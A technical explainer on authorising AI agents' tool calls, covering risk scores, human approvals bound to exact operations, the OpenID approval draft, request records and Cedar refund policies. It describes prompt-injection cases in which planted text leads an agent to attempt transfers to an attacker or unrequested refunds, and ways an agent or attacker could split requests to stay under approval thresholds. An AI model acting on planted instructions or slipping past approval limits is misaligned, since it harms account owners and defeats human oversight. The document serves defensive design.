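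The formula also leaves out the amount of a transfer. In a demonstration, planted text led an agent to attempt two transfers of $9,999 to an attacker, and the protocol denied both with a score of 80. It then denied a legitimate $50 transfer to a savings account with the same score. Fernandez says a real deployment would classify the savings account as sensitive instead of restricted, which would send the transfer to a person. But a $50 transfer and a $9,999 transfer to the same account would still score the same. Fernandez also found that an attacker who knows the formula can keep every request below the denial threshold.

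Fernandez's score uses weights that a person can read and check. Zhang and colleagues instead tuned theirs on example calls. Their score combines a fixed rating of each tool with evidence about the request and the session. They built 3,000 example calls by expanding initial cases with templates and a language model, and compared the methods on two sets of 450 kept out of the tuning. One measure was the share of dangerous calls a company would find by reviewing only the 10% of calls with the highest scores. Random selection would find 10% of the dangerous calls.

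| Method | Familiar kinds of attack | Prompt injection, absent from the tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rating of the tool | 12.2% | 2.3% |
| Combined score | 11.8% | 15.2% |

Context helped against the unfamiliar attacks, where the fixed rating did worse than chance, but the combined score still missed most of the dangerous calls. When the researchers used the combined score to stop calls, one setting caught 52% of the malicious calls in the prompt-injection set but wrongly blocked 34% of the harmless ones. Another blocked no harmless calls but caught only 16% of the malicious ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a score can help decide which calls to review but should not replace fixed screening.

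Fixed classes are the better basis for refunds. North's manager can read the $100 rule, test it and predict what it will do, and no combination of reassuring signs can make `delete_account` permissible. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has a similar safeguard, although it rates whole agents instead of single calls. It places an agent in the high-risk tier if any one of its risk dimensions is high, so low ratings on the other dimensions cannot offset the high one.

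A company can still add a risk score, as long as the score can only make the checks stricter. A $40 refund at 3 a.m., after twenty others in an hour, could then go to the manager even though refunds in its class normally go through without approval.

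## The approval: what a human agreed to, and for how long

A customer of North bought two lamps for $400 each on order 4452, and one arrived broken. Ana asks the agent to refund $400. The amount is above $100, so the gateway holds the call until North's manager agrees. An approval is the record that an entitled person agreed to one proposed operation.

A standing grant, such as the rule that clerks may refund up to $100, covers future calls that nobody has described yet. Ana gave consent when she first let the agent use her authority, before this refund existed. A repeated login would confirm that Ana is at the keyboard, but not whether the manager approves the refund.

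CIBA, an OpenID standard, lets a user confirm a login or give consent on a separate device, such as a phone, and then issues a new token. McGuinness argues that this does not solve the agent's problem, because the agent usually has valid tokens already and needs a decision about one further action. A fresh login can still help show that the approver is present. In *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do*, Stevens (2026) describes an employee who signs in again shortly before approving a customer email that an agent drafted, with the sign-in and the approval kept as separate records.

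### The states of an approval

| From | Event | To |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The gateway files a request | Pending |
| Pending | An entitled approver agrees | Granted |
| Pending | An entitled approver declines | Refused |
| Pending | Nobody answers before the deadline | Expired |
| Granted | The time limit for using the approval passes | Expired |
| Granted | The gateway starts the approved call | Used |

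Ana can also cancel a pending request, and the manager can withdraw an unused approval. The gateway may run the call only when the state is "granted". If it cannot read or recognise the state, it should treat the approval as absent.

The deadline for answering an approval request should be separate from the deadline for carrying out the approved action. If a manager has until 6 p.m. to answer a refund request and agrees at 5:59, the refund should not fail a minute later.

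### Why a true/false field fails

Suppose the gateway records the manager's answer as `approved: true` in Ana's session. The agent then reads a planted instruction and requests a $400 refund on order 4458, which also belongs to North. The gateway allows the refund because the user, shop and amount are the same as before and the field is still true, but the manager never saw order 4458.

The gateway will treat two calls the same way if they differ only in something the approval does not record. The company can therefore decide what to record by considering how a later call might differ from the one the manager saw.

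| How a later call could go wrong | What the approval has to record |
|---|---|
| It has a different order, amount or destination | The exact operation |
| Another clerk or another agent makes it | The requester, here Ana and the support agent |
| It comes from a session at South | The tenant |
| The person who agreed had no right to | The approver |
| It arrives next month | An expiry time |
| It arrives twice | Whether the gateway has used the approval |

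The last row matters for order 4452 because the customer paid $800. Two $400 refunds would not exceed that amount, so the payment system might accept the second.

The requester is the least obvious entry, because the same $400 would go to the same customer if another of North's clerks used Ana's approval. It matters who asked, since the manager may have agreed because Ana had inspected the lamp. The gateway also needs the requester's identity to check whether somebody approved their own request.

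### Binding the approval to the operation

Under European payment rules, the code a payer enters to approve a payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, and changing either one makes the code invalid. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes this rule and extends it to every argument of a tool call.

1. It takes the call and adds the facts that the model should not supply, such as the shop and the card that paid.
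2. It writes the result in a standard form, so that the same operation always produces the same text. JSON allows fields in any order and with any spacing, and a standard called RFC 8785 fixes both.
3. It computes a hash of that text with SHA-256 and stores it in the approval.

The text for the lamp refund might be:

```
{"amount":400,"capability":"refund","currency":"USD",
 "destination":"original-card","order_id":"4452","tenant":"north"}
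```

(The line break is only for the page.) Changing 4452 to 4458 produces a different hash, so the approval no longer fits.

RFC 8785 still treats the number 400 and the text "400" as different values, so the gateway should first convert arguments to the types in the tool's schema. If a difference remains, the manager has to approve the same refund twice, which is only a nuisance. Leaving out a field that matters is more serious because, without the currency, for example, an approval for 400 dollars would also fit 400 pounds.

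The manager will not read a hash, so the gateway also has to display the operation. In Kodathala and colleagues' design, the gateway generates this display from the stored call and puts any explanation from the agent in a box marked as untrusted. If the agent wrote the whole message, the manager could approve "refund for a broken lamp" while the call paid for something else. The gateway then runs the stored call, so the agent cannot submit a different one. But in four of the eight agent runtimes where they could measure this, the call could still be changed after approval.

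Some approval screens let the approver edit the arguments as well as accept or reject them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds this option in LangChain. If the manager lowers the refund from $400 to $300, the gateway has to compute a new hash and discard the original request.

The hash can cover more than the arguments. Stevens hashes the employee, the task, the support ticket and the exact arguments together, including the recipients of the email. *SUDP* (2026) adds the user's signature on a value computed from the session and a hash of the operation. The program that holds the service's secret recomputes that value before acting, and the two values differ if anyone has changed the operation. Each request works only once, and the agent never receives the reusable secret.

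### Who may approve

One of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* asked for confirmation before a destructive reset and then double-checked, but the person it asked had no authority to approve the reset. Kodathala and colleagues point out that both confirmations came from the non-owner who had requested it, in the same conversation.

The gateway therefore has to verify the approver's identity and check whether they may approve this kind of operation at this shop. The approver's answer also has to arrive by a route the agent cannot write to. A "yes" in the chat could come from Carla, if she is in the channel, or from the agent's own software, if an attacker controls it.

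Whether Ana may approve her own request depends on what the approval is for. If the company wants to confirm that the agent understood her, Ana is the right person to ask. She would probably notice that she never requested the planted refund on order 4420. Stevens's email agent works this way.

The $100 rule, by contrast, is meant to limit what Ana can do. If she could approve her own $400 refund, she could get past the limit with one extra click. Someone else has to approve it, and the same applies when the manager requests a refund. The gateway should check that the requester and the approver are different people, not just different accounts, since a manager might have two accounts or make the request through an agent.

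A small shop may have only one manager. The OpenID draft described below requires a check for self-approval and conflicts of interest, but lets a company make an explicit exception if it records each use. North could let its manager approve such refunds alone and have the owner review them every week.

### The OpenID Access Request and Approval Profile

McGuinness says that at many companies, when an agent reaches a limit, somebody gets a Slack message and clicks "approve", and the company widens an allowlist that nobody revisits. The approval isn't linked to the call that the system refused.

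*AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common procedure for approving access requests. The AuthZEN working group adopted it as a draft in May. The procedure adds an access request service, which collects the approval, to the existing enforcement and decision points. Each company still chooses its own approvers, screens and workflow.

The OpenID Foundation (2026) illustrates the procedure with an agent that helps to pay vendors and attempts a transfer above a set threshold. With the draft's details filled in, the steps are:

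1. The gateway asks the decision point whether the transfer may go ahead.
2. The decision point returns a denial, but marks it as requestable, meaning that an approval could change the result. The denial includes an identifier for this evaluation and a deadline for filing a request.
3. The gateway sends a request to the access request service, with the evaluation identifier and the details of the transfer. The service checks that these details match the denied transfer.
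4. The service returns a task handle, which is an unguessable identifier with an address for checking progress. The agent's software can save the handle and continue with other work. After a restart, another process can use the handle if it has the right credentials.
5. A manager approves the transfer through the company's usual system. The gateway finds this out by checking the task or receiving a notification, and it obtains an approval with its own identifier and expiry time.
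6. The gateway asks the decision point about the transfer again, this time with the approval attached. The decision point applies the policy in force at that moment. If it now answers yes, the gateway releases the payment.

The denial in the second step could look like this:

```
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": {
    "evaluation_id": "eval-7301",
    "reason": "approval_required",
    "access_request": {
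      "template": "manager_approval",
      "expires_at": "2026-12-04T10:10:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

The `access_request` object allows the gateway to request access after a denial. The evaluation identifier prevents the gateway from receiving a denial for one payment and filing a request for another. If the access request service cannot look up the decision point's records, the decision point supplies a signed token that describes the denied operation.

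The gateway must not release the payment at the second step or the fifth. The task's status doesn't reliably show whether an approval is still valid, because a task changes state only once. It goes from pending to approved, denied, expired, cancelled or failed, or to partial if it bundles several requests with mixed results. A task marked "approved" therefore keeps that status even after the manager withdraws the approval.

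A company that used the draft for refunds would have to add two restrictions. By default, an approval covers the subject, the resource, the action and any parts of the context that the decision point lists as relevant. If the company's COAZ mapping puts the amount in the context and the decision point doesn't list it, an approval to refund $400 on order 4452 would also cover an $800 refund on that order.

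The draft also requires approvals to expire but does not limit them to one use. McGuinness expects many approvals to cover a class of calls, and gives the example of one that lets an agent use a company's customer-record tools for seven days. Such an approval saves many prompts for searches, but it works much like a standing grant. For refunds, the company itself has to mark each approval as used.

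### Can an approval create authority?

Zhou and Zhang, in their November 2026 survey, define an approval as an explicit confirmation that "permits a sensitive operation or expands that grant". The grant is the part of the user's authority that the user has delegated to the agent. The OpenID Foundation treats approval as one input to a decision and holds that "policy remains the decision-maker". A manager's agreement can give the agent a right it did not have under the survey's definition, whereas under the Foundation's it supplies a fact that an existing rule requires.

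The draft is less clear-cut. In it, McGuinness writes that "the authority does not yet exist" at a requestable denial and that a workflow has to produce it. Elsewhere, McGuinness explains that an approval alone creates no durable authority, because the decision point can still refuse.

The wording makes no difference to the lamp refund, because the company's policy already allows refunds above $100 with the manager's approval. But the policy always refuses refunds to a new bank account. If an approval could expand authority without limit, the manager's agreement would be enough to send one. Under the OpenID procedure, the decision point returns an ordinary denial and nobody can file a request, so the company would have to change its policy first.

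Zhou and Zhang keep every grant within the organisation's policy and accept an expansion only from an authorised source, which is stricter than their definition might suggest. In their example, a user lets an agent send a summary to a partner's contact. The agent can use a trusted directory to identify that contact as Alice, because this only settles a choice within the grant. If a document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, following it would expand the grant, so it needs an approval.

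The company's policy may already have allowed the user to write to Bob. Separating what the user has delegated to the agent from what the company permits therefore resolves much of the dispute. An approval can expand the delegation, but not beyond what the company permits.

The OpenID wording is still better for a gateway because it lets an administrator read the policy and list every operation that an approval could allow. If approvals could override the policy, the limit would be whatever a busy manager might agree to.

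### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of this coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so this figure alone doesn't show whether users would refuse a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

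Anthropic used these results to argue for its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than someone spending real money. For these reasons, I don't expect North's manager to miss exactly 86% of bad refunds. The decline within sessions is more useful, because it compares people under the same conditions.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group judged every action, and a second relied on a model to review each action. A third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

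The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so its participants again made most decisions when the agent was about to act. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet the share of unrequested activity they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that judged everything. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group. Fewer prompts did not make people more careful here, but the study does not establish why, because Yan compared whole designs.

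Other, weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants reported using "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and files. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine but does not show what the script will do.

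A company should be careful about treating a high approval rate as a sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. If the gateway turned ten approvals in a row into a standing grant, it might be basing that grant on requests the manager approved without reading.

#### Which calls should ask

These findings support asking for approval rarely, for calls that could do serious damage and are hard to undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a suitable order: refuse what is forbidden, allow what is low-risk, and send only the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do.

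*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to agents that help scientists run jobs on shared computers. Reading never needs approval, and neither do edits inside the user's project folders. Writing anywhere else always needs approval, because the agent could otherwise change its own permission settings. So does submitting a job, even if the user has switched off prompts for routine commands. Most users so far have been the developers and their collaborators, so it is still unclear whether others will read these prompts.

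The shops' policy already follows this order, so the manager sees only the refunds above $100. Each prompt should show the amount, the order, the destination, the requester and any earlier refunds on the same order.

Even so, the company should assume that the manager will sometimes approve a bad request. It could refuse any refund above $1,000, even with approval, to limit the loss from one careless click.

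### What can change before the call runs

Suppose the manager approves the lamp refund at 10 a.m. but the agent's task stalls until 3 p.m. By then another clerk may have refunded the lamp, Ana may have changed jobs, or the manager may have withdrawn the approval. In ticket-based access, an approval stays usable after the reasons for it have gone, which McGuinness considers the dominant failure of that approach.

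The second evaluation in the OpenID procedure is meant to close the gap. The expiry time sets only the latest moment of use, and the decision point must also check for earlier withdrawal. If it refuses the call despite the approval, it should give a reason, so that the agent's software does not keep retrying. The draft defines five:

| Reason | What has happened | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| `approval_expired` | The time ran out, or someone withdrew or replaced the approval | Request a new approval |
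| `out_of_scope` | The approval is valid but does not cover this call | Request a new approval |
| `grant_pending` | The approval is valid, but another system has not yet applied the change | Wait and retry |
| `policy_denied` | Current policy, the person's status or the level of risk forbids the call | Stop |
| `approval_unverifiable` | The decision point cannot verify the approval | Stop |

A hash can still match when the thing the arguments refer to has changed. Kodathala and colleagues cite a report of approvals in which a symbolic link, a file name that points to another file, resolved to a different file from the one the dialog had shown. Similarly, order 4452 keeps its number after another clerk refunds the lamp. The gateway should therefore save the facts that the manager relied on, such as the total already refunded, and check them again just before the call runs.

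The gateway also has to check the approval and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two copies of the call arrive together, the gateway could check both before marking the approval as used, and the customer would be paid twice.

A timeout from the payment system is harder to handle because the gateway cannot determine whether the $400 has left North's account. Zhou and Zhang point out that withdrawing permission at this stage prevents a retry but does not reveal what happened to the first attempt. The approval should stay marked as used while the gateway checks the outcome with the payment system. If the payment system can detect duplicates, the gateway can instead resend the refund under the same identifier.

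However, Zhou and Zhang note that after a timeout an agent may change the arguments or split the request instead of repeating the same call, and ordinary duplicate detection will miss this. Two refunds of $200 would not match the approved hash, so each would need a new approval. Four refunds of $100 would need no approval, so the company still needs its limit on total refunds.

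## The request record and the rule that decides

When Ana's agent asks for the $400 refund on order 4452, its tool call contains only an order number and an amount. The gateway adds the other facts it needs and puts everything into a request record, the set of fields it uses to make one decision. An error in the record can make a correct rule produce the wrong decision. For example, if the record identifies Carla as Ana, the rule will let Carla refund North's orders.

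### Thirteen fields instead of six

*Chapter 4. Tool Gateway, Approval, and Audit Trail* gives six fields as a useful minimum: `actor_id`, `actor_type`, `tenant_id`, `requested_capability`, `risk_class` and `approval_state`. These are enough to keep the nightly job away from refunds, but not to enforce the rest of the shops' policy. The record has only one `actor_id`, which can identify Ana or her agent but not both. It also has only one `tenant_id`, although the tenant check compares the session's shop with the order's. No field identifies the order, and an `approval_state` of "granted" does not show which call the manager approved.

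The chapter's sample policy is even narrower. It has no entry for the tenant, so it would treat the two clerks the same no matter what the record contained.

A fuller record for the lamp refund might be:

```
{
  "request_id": "req-5127",
  "received_at": "2026-12-04T10:02:11Z",
  "person": "user-2093",
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "actor_type": "agent-for-person",
  "delegation_chain": ["user-2093", "support-agent"],
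  "session_tenant": "north",
  "capability": "refund",
  "target": {"type": "order", "id": "4452", "tenant": "north"},
  "arguments": {"order_id": "4452", "amount": 400},
  "argument_hash": "sha256:9c41...",
  "risk_class": "high",
  "approval": {"state": "absent"}
}
```

Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call with nearly the same parts. They also include the scope delegated for the task and evidence of where the content behind the call came from (its provenance).

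### Where each field comes from

| Field | Right source | What goes wrong with another source |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | The gateway creates it | An old decision could answer a new call |
| Time | The gateway's own clock | An expired approval looks current |
| Person | Verified token or signed message | Carla can pass as Ana |
| Agent | The agent's own verified credential | A limited agent can borrow another's rights |
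| Actor type | Derived from the verified credentials | The nightly job can pass as a clerk |
| Delegation chain | Verified token | An agent in the middle can disappear |
| Session's tenant | Verified token, or the job's registration | A session at South can pass as one at North |
| Capability | Derived from the company's mapping of tools | A refund can pass as a read |
| Target | The model writes the order number; the gateway looks up the owner | South's order can pass as North's |
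| Arguments | The model writes them | No harm from this alone, if the tool runs exactly what the gateway checked |
| Argument hash | The gateway computes it | The hash of an approved call can accompany a different one |
| Risk class | Derived from policy and the arguments | A $400 refund can skip the manager |
| Approval | Looked up in the approval records | The agent can approve its own call |

Some fields depend on others, so the gateway has to build the record in order:

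1. It gives the request an identifier and a time, then verifies the credentials. These supply the person, the agent, the chain and the session's tenant.
2. It maps the tool to a capability and finds the argument that holds the order number.
3. It looks up the order's tenant, the card that paid and any earlier refunds.
4. It writes the operation in standard form and computes the hash.
5. It derives the risk class.
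6. It searches the approval records for one that fits.

The model specifies only what the call would do and does not supply the facts that would justify it. Zhou and Zhang apply the same distinction to everything in the model's context, which can inform a decision but does not grant authority.

A separate decision point cannot correct a false value in the request it receives from the gateway. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), the AuthZEN standard for queries to a decision point, assumes that the decision point must trust the gateway's values, because the gateway has to enforce the result anyway.

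AegisAgent's *Runtime authorization API* documents a gateway for agents' tool calls whose request record draws on both good and doubtful sources. The request has a field for the agent's ID, but the gateway ignores it and identifies the agent from its token. The gateway also looks up each action's risk level in its own register. But the user field is optional, and the calling software fills it in. The documented policy query omits the user, so if one agent served both shops, the policy could not distinguish Ana from Carla. The calling software also marks whether an action changes anything, so a programmer who marked refunds as read-only would switch off some of the stricter checks.

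The person field should hold an identifier that the company never reuses. The security guidance for Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, gives the example of an employee called Alice who leaves. If a new employee gets the username `alice`, she also gets any of the first Alice's rights that the company forgot to remove. The token shown earlier has the same weakness because it identified Ana by her email address.

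If an agent repeats a request identifier, AegisAgent returns the original decision without evaluating the policy again. This is convenient after a lost connection, but a gateway that does it should also check that the argument hash is the same. Otherwise, it could return the "allow" for a $40 call in response to a $4,000 call. Under McGuinness's draft on approvals, reusing an identifier for a different request returns an error.

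#### Earlier refunds and provenance

The company's limit on total refunds requires looking up another value, the amount refunded so far. *Governed Action Protocol (GAP)* (Shovan, 2026), an individual draft, lets a grant specify which argument to add up, the maximum total and the period it covers. Several grants can share one total, so an agent can't use up one allowance and move on to the next. As with approvals, the gateway has to check and update the total in one step.

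Provenance could help catch the instruction planted in Ana's own session, which identity checks miss. AegisAgent attaches one of six trust labels to the source behind a call. Its standard policy forbids changes that come from an untrusted outside source and requires approval if the source is a customer or unknown. This would stop the refund planted in the help article, but only if some software had traced the call to the article and labelled the article correctly. Ana spends much of her day acting on customers' messages, so under this policy even a $40 refund might need a manager's approval.

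### Allow, deny or approval needed

The shops' policy needs three outcomes:

```
decide(r):
  if a required field is missing or unverified:   DENY
  if any prohibition covers r:                    DENY
  if r.session_tenant != r.target.tenant:         DENY
  for each actor in r (person, agent or job):
    if no permission covers that actor's call:    DENY
  if policy requires no approval for r:           ALLOW
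  if the approval fits r and is still usable:     ALLOW
  if the manager has refused this call:           DENY
  otherwise:                                      APPROVAL NEEDED
```

The loop applies the intersection rule to Ana and her agent. The nightly job is the only actor in its calls. The line about refusals prevents the agent from resending a request until the manager gives in.

The gateway denies any call that no rule permits, so a new tool is unusable until somebody writes a rule permitting it. The opposite default would allow any call that no rule prohibits. *Brain API* (2026) describes the effect of that default on Cedar policies as "a silent and total inversion of intent".

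Every check that could deny the call outright comes before the approval check, so the manager never receives a request that would fail even if approved.

Other designs have more outcomes. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* has four: allow, warn, deny and escalate. The similarly named Agent Control Standard from OWASP, a software-security organisation, has five, according to *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026). A warning still lets the call proceed, which may suit a programmer who is watching a coding agent, but the gateway should hold a $400 refund until the manager has answered.

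### Fifty-four requests

With two shops, there are few enough combinations to check them all. There are three callers: the agent acting for Ana, the agent acting for Carla, and the nightly job. The target can belong to North or South. The operation can be reading an article, refunding $400 or deleting an account. There may be no approval, a valid approval for this exact call, or a valid approval for a different call. This gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 requests.

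| Operation | Caller | Target at the caller's own shop | Target at the other shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an article | Ana, Carla or the job | 9 allowed | 9 denied |
| Refund $400 | Ana or Carla | 2 allowed, 4 awaiting approval | 6 denied |
| Refund $400 | The job | 3 denied | 3 denied |
| Delete an account | Ana, Carla or the job | 9 denied | 9 denied |

The rule allows 11 requests, holds 4 for approval and denies 39. Each caller can read its own shop's articles under all three approval conditions, because reading needs no approval. These reads account for nine of the allowed requests. The other two are refunds by Ana at North and Carla at South, each with a matching approval. The gateway holds these refunds if the clerk has no approval or has one for a different call.

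A validator that checks only names and arguments would refuse the 18 deletions and admit the other 36 requests. Of those 36, 25 should not run, because the full rule denies 21 and the other 4 still need a manager's approval.

Removing one check at a time shows what each contributes:

| What the gateway leaves out | Requests it runs | Of these, should not run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | 0 |
| The difference between a clerk and the job | 12 | 1 |
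| The link between an approval and its call | 13 | 2 |
| All checks on approvals | 15 | 4 |
| The tenant comparison | 22 | 11 |
| Everything except names and arguments | 36 | 25 |

These counts do not measure how often each mistake would happen or how much harm it would do. Nine of the 11 wrong calls without a tenant comparison only read an article, while both wrong calls in the third row pay out $400.

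The count is also a reason to check approvals last. If the gateway sent every refund without a fitting approval to a manager before checking the caller and the tenant, managers would receive 12 requests instead of 4. The gateway would have to deny the 8 extra requests even if the managers approved them.

### The refund rule in Cedar

A Cedar query has a principal, an action, a resource and a context, which holds any further facts. Cedar then combines the rules as follows: if any `forbid` rule matches, the answer is Deny; otherwise, if any `permit` rule matches, it is Allow; if neither kind matches, it is Deny. The shops' rule for refunds could be:

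```
permit (
  principal is Clerk,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource is Order
) when {
  principal.tenant == resource.tenant &&
  context.agent == "support-agent" &&
  (context.amount <= 100 || context.approval_fits)
};
```

The lines in round brackets limit the rule to clerks who refund orders. The conditions require that the clerk and the order belong to the same shop, that the call comes through the support agent, and that either the amount is at most $100 or an approval matches the call. The agent goes in the context because a query has only one principal, which here is the clerk. The gateway computes `approval_fits` for each call by comparing the call with the stored approval, which avoids the problem with a lasting `approved: true`.

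Cedar returns Deny for Ana's $400 refund if she has no approval, and also if Carla requests the same refund. To tell the two apart, the gateway can repeat the query with only `approval_fits` changed to true. If the answer changes to Allow, only the approval is missing. The gateway uses this second answer to choose between "deny" and "approval needed", never to release a call. The answer would change for four of the 54 requests. AegisAgent instead uses an annotation on a `permit` rule to turn its "allow" into a requirement for approval.

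The tenant condition compares two properties that both vary from call to call. Simpler rule languages can compare a property only with a fixed value, so the company would need separate rules for every shop. *Brain API* reports that such a language could not express 24 of 35 statements in Cedar's published example policies, because those statements compare one entity with another.

#### Cedar on AWS's gateway

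AWS made Cedar policies generally available on its agent gateway in March (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example rule that lets only the user John issue refunds. The accompanying text sets the limit at "$500 or less", but the rule allows only amounts below 500, so it would not permit a refund of exactly $500. The company should test its own rule with exactly $100, which needs no approval. The AWS rule also identifies John by username, contrary to Cedar's guidance.

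The shops' rule would not work on that gateway as written. Under AWS's *Schema constraints*, the principal comes from the caller's token, the action is the tool, the resource is the gateway itself, and the context contains only the tool's arguments. The query has no order with a tenant and no approval. (AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* mentions conditions on the time of day, which this schema does not seem to allow.)

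A rule there could compare the shop in Ana's token with a `shop` argument, but the model would write that argument. If the model wrote "north" beside one of South's order numbers, the comparison would pass. The company would have to compare tenants somewhere else, such as in the refund service.

### AuthZEN's true or false

The AuthZEN API lets a gateway work with different decision points without learning each one's format. Olivier, who co-chairs the working group, explains that it defines only the interface between the two and no policy language, so the company could still write its rules in Cedar. For the lamp refund, the gateway could send:

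```
{
  "subject": {"type": "user", "id": "user-2093",
              "properties": {"tenant": "north"}},
  "action": {"name": "refund"},
  "resource": {"type": "order", "id": "4452",
               "properties": {"tenant": "north"}},
  "context": {"agent": "support-agent", "amount": 400,
              "time": "2026-12-04T10:02:11Z"}
}
```

A request must include a subject, an action and a resource, and may include a context. The response has a `decision` field, which is true or false, and may include its own context with reasons or instructions.

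A denial is different from an error. Gazitt and colleagues specify that a denial arrives with HTTP status 200, the code for success, and `"decision": false`. If the gateway leaves out the resource, it receives status 400 and no decision. The call must not run in either case, but the company should respond differently. A denial may mean Ana tried something she is not allowed to do, whereas status 400 probably means the gateway has a bug.

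This API has no separate value for "approval needed", so McGuinness's draft uses a requestable denial. A gateway that does not recognise the `access_request` object still reads `false` and stops the call. A fourth verdict such as "escalate" lacks this safeguard, because an older gateway would need a separate rule for unrecognised values.

The opposite arrangement, returning `true` on condition that the manager approves, would be dangerous because a gateway that ignored the condition would pay the $400. Gazitt and colleagues allow a gateway to reject a `true` if it does not understand the accompanying context, but do not require it to.

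A bare `false` doesn't separate "never" from "not yet", as McGuinness's blog post *Authorization denied is no longer enough* points out. Baran (2026), in *Not every authorization decision is allow or deny*, adds that the calling program then needs its own copy of the rule to work out what to do. If the company raised the threshold from $100 to $150, a program with the old copy would keep sending $120 refunds to the manager. Baran, of Cerbos, wrote in August that nothing yet implemented McGuinness's draft, so a company that wants "not yet" as a third outcome may have to define its own marker for now.

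For `refund_bulk`, which covers several orders, the API accepts several authorisation requests in one message. The gateway can request all the decisions, or have the decision point stop at the first denial or the first permission. Stopping at the first permission would be wrong, because permission for one of North's orders could then allow refunds on South's orders without checking them. The gateway should run the call only if every decision is true.

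### When rules conflict

Suppose the company finds a bug in the refund tool and adds a `forbid` rule to disable it temporarily, a use that AWS lists for such rules. The new rule conflicts with the one that permits Ana's refunds, which is still in force. In Cedar, the `forbid` rule wins. AWS notes that the rules have no order, so it does not matter which was written first.

Two permissions can also conflict, in which case the less restrictive one applies. Suppose an old rule lets clerks refund any order at their own shop for any amount. One matching `permit` is enough, so the old rule would allow Ana's $400 refund without an approval, despite the newer rule's $100 threshold. The company should therefore write any limit that must always hold as a prohibition. Here, it would prohibit refunds above $100 without a fitting approval.

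An exception then has to go in the prohibition's `unless` clause. This is less convenient than adding a permission, but the exception is easier to find. AWS stresses that the clause only switches off the prohibition, so a separate `permit` rule still has to match.

Kodathala's gateway uses an order of precedence instead. A policy for one user outranks the policy for the workspace, which outranks the built-in default. This makes exceptions easy to add, but if Ana has her own policy permitting refunds, a new workspace-wide ban on refunds may not apply to her.

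### When a field is missing

Cedar skips a rule if it meets an error while evaluating it. If the gateway leaves out the amount, the `permit` rule for refunds produces an error and drops out, and Cedar denies the call by default. With a prohibition, the same behaviour is dangerous. The company's ban on refunds to any account except the card that paid could be written like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
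when { context.destination != "original-card" };
```

If the gateway forgets to include the destination, Cedar skips this rule. The `permit` rule can then allow a refund to whatever account the model chose. A safer version forbids the refund unless the field is both present and correct:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
unless { context has destination &&
         context.destination == "original-card" };
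```

Cedar's designers considered denying a request whenever any rule produced an error, but decided against it because one faulty rule added to a hundred working ones could suddenly stop every request. Cedar lists any errors alongside its answer, and the gateway can deny the call if there are any. For refunds it probably should, since an hour without refunds is a smaller loss than payments to strangers. Cedar's validator also catches this mistake before a rule goes live, if the company has supplied a schema that marks the field as optional.

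A misspelt field can have the same effect as a missing one. The AuthZEN API requires each side to ignore fields it does not recognise, so if a query spelt the field `destinaton`, the policy would receive no destination.

Some incomplete records look valid. If the gateway loses Ana's identity, the record describes the support agent acting as itself, with rights at both shops. The company can prevent this by registering the support agent as always acting for a person, so that any record without a person fails.

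### What a denial should tell the agent

A denial has to be clear enough that the agent's software does not treat it as the tool's answer, so Kodathala's gateway returns it as a protocol error. The agent also needs information on what it can do next.

| Cause | Message to the agent | Entry in the company's log |
|---|---|---|
| No approval yet | Waiting for a manager; continue with other work | Request identifier and argument hash |
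| Ana's session, South's order | Order not found | The two tenants |
| Request to delete an account | Agents cannot do this; do not retry | The prohibition that matched |
| Order database unavailable | Temporary fault; try again later | The failed lookup |

In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), as in the OpenID draft, the agent can do other work while an approval is pending. If the approver declines, the agent receives the reason and can pass it on. In Uchibeke's design, each denial contains a code for software and an explanation for people, for example that the recipient is not on the allowed list.

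Too much explanation can reveal private information. Baran notes that telling an outsider that the account owner must approve a request confirms that the account exists. Shovan requires an HTTP 404 ("not found") response instead of a 403 ("forbidden") if the caller has no right to know that something exists. An example in the AuthZEN standard has separate reasons for administrators and users, so the gateway can log the administrator's reason and send the user's.

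The refund threshold is a harder case. Baran's sample denial includes the user's limit, which helps the gateway choose the right procedure. But if the gateway passes the figure to the model, the agent may split Ana's refund into smaller ones to stay under the limit. Leaving the figure out makes this less likely, though Ana knows the limit and may mention it herself.

The log should contain the whole request record as well as the reason. Cedar lists the rules that decided a request, but the list is empty when it denies a call because no rule permitted it. Only the record can then show whether Ana lacked the right or the gateway had the wrong shop.

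## Turning the decision into an enforced boundary

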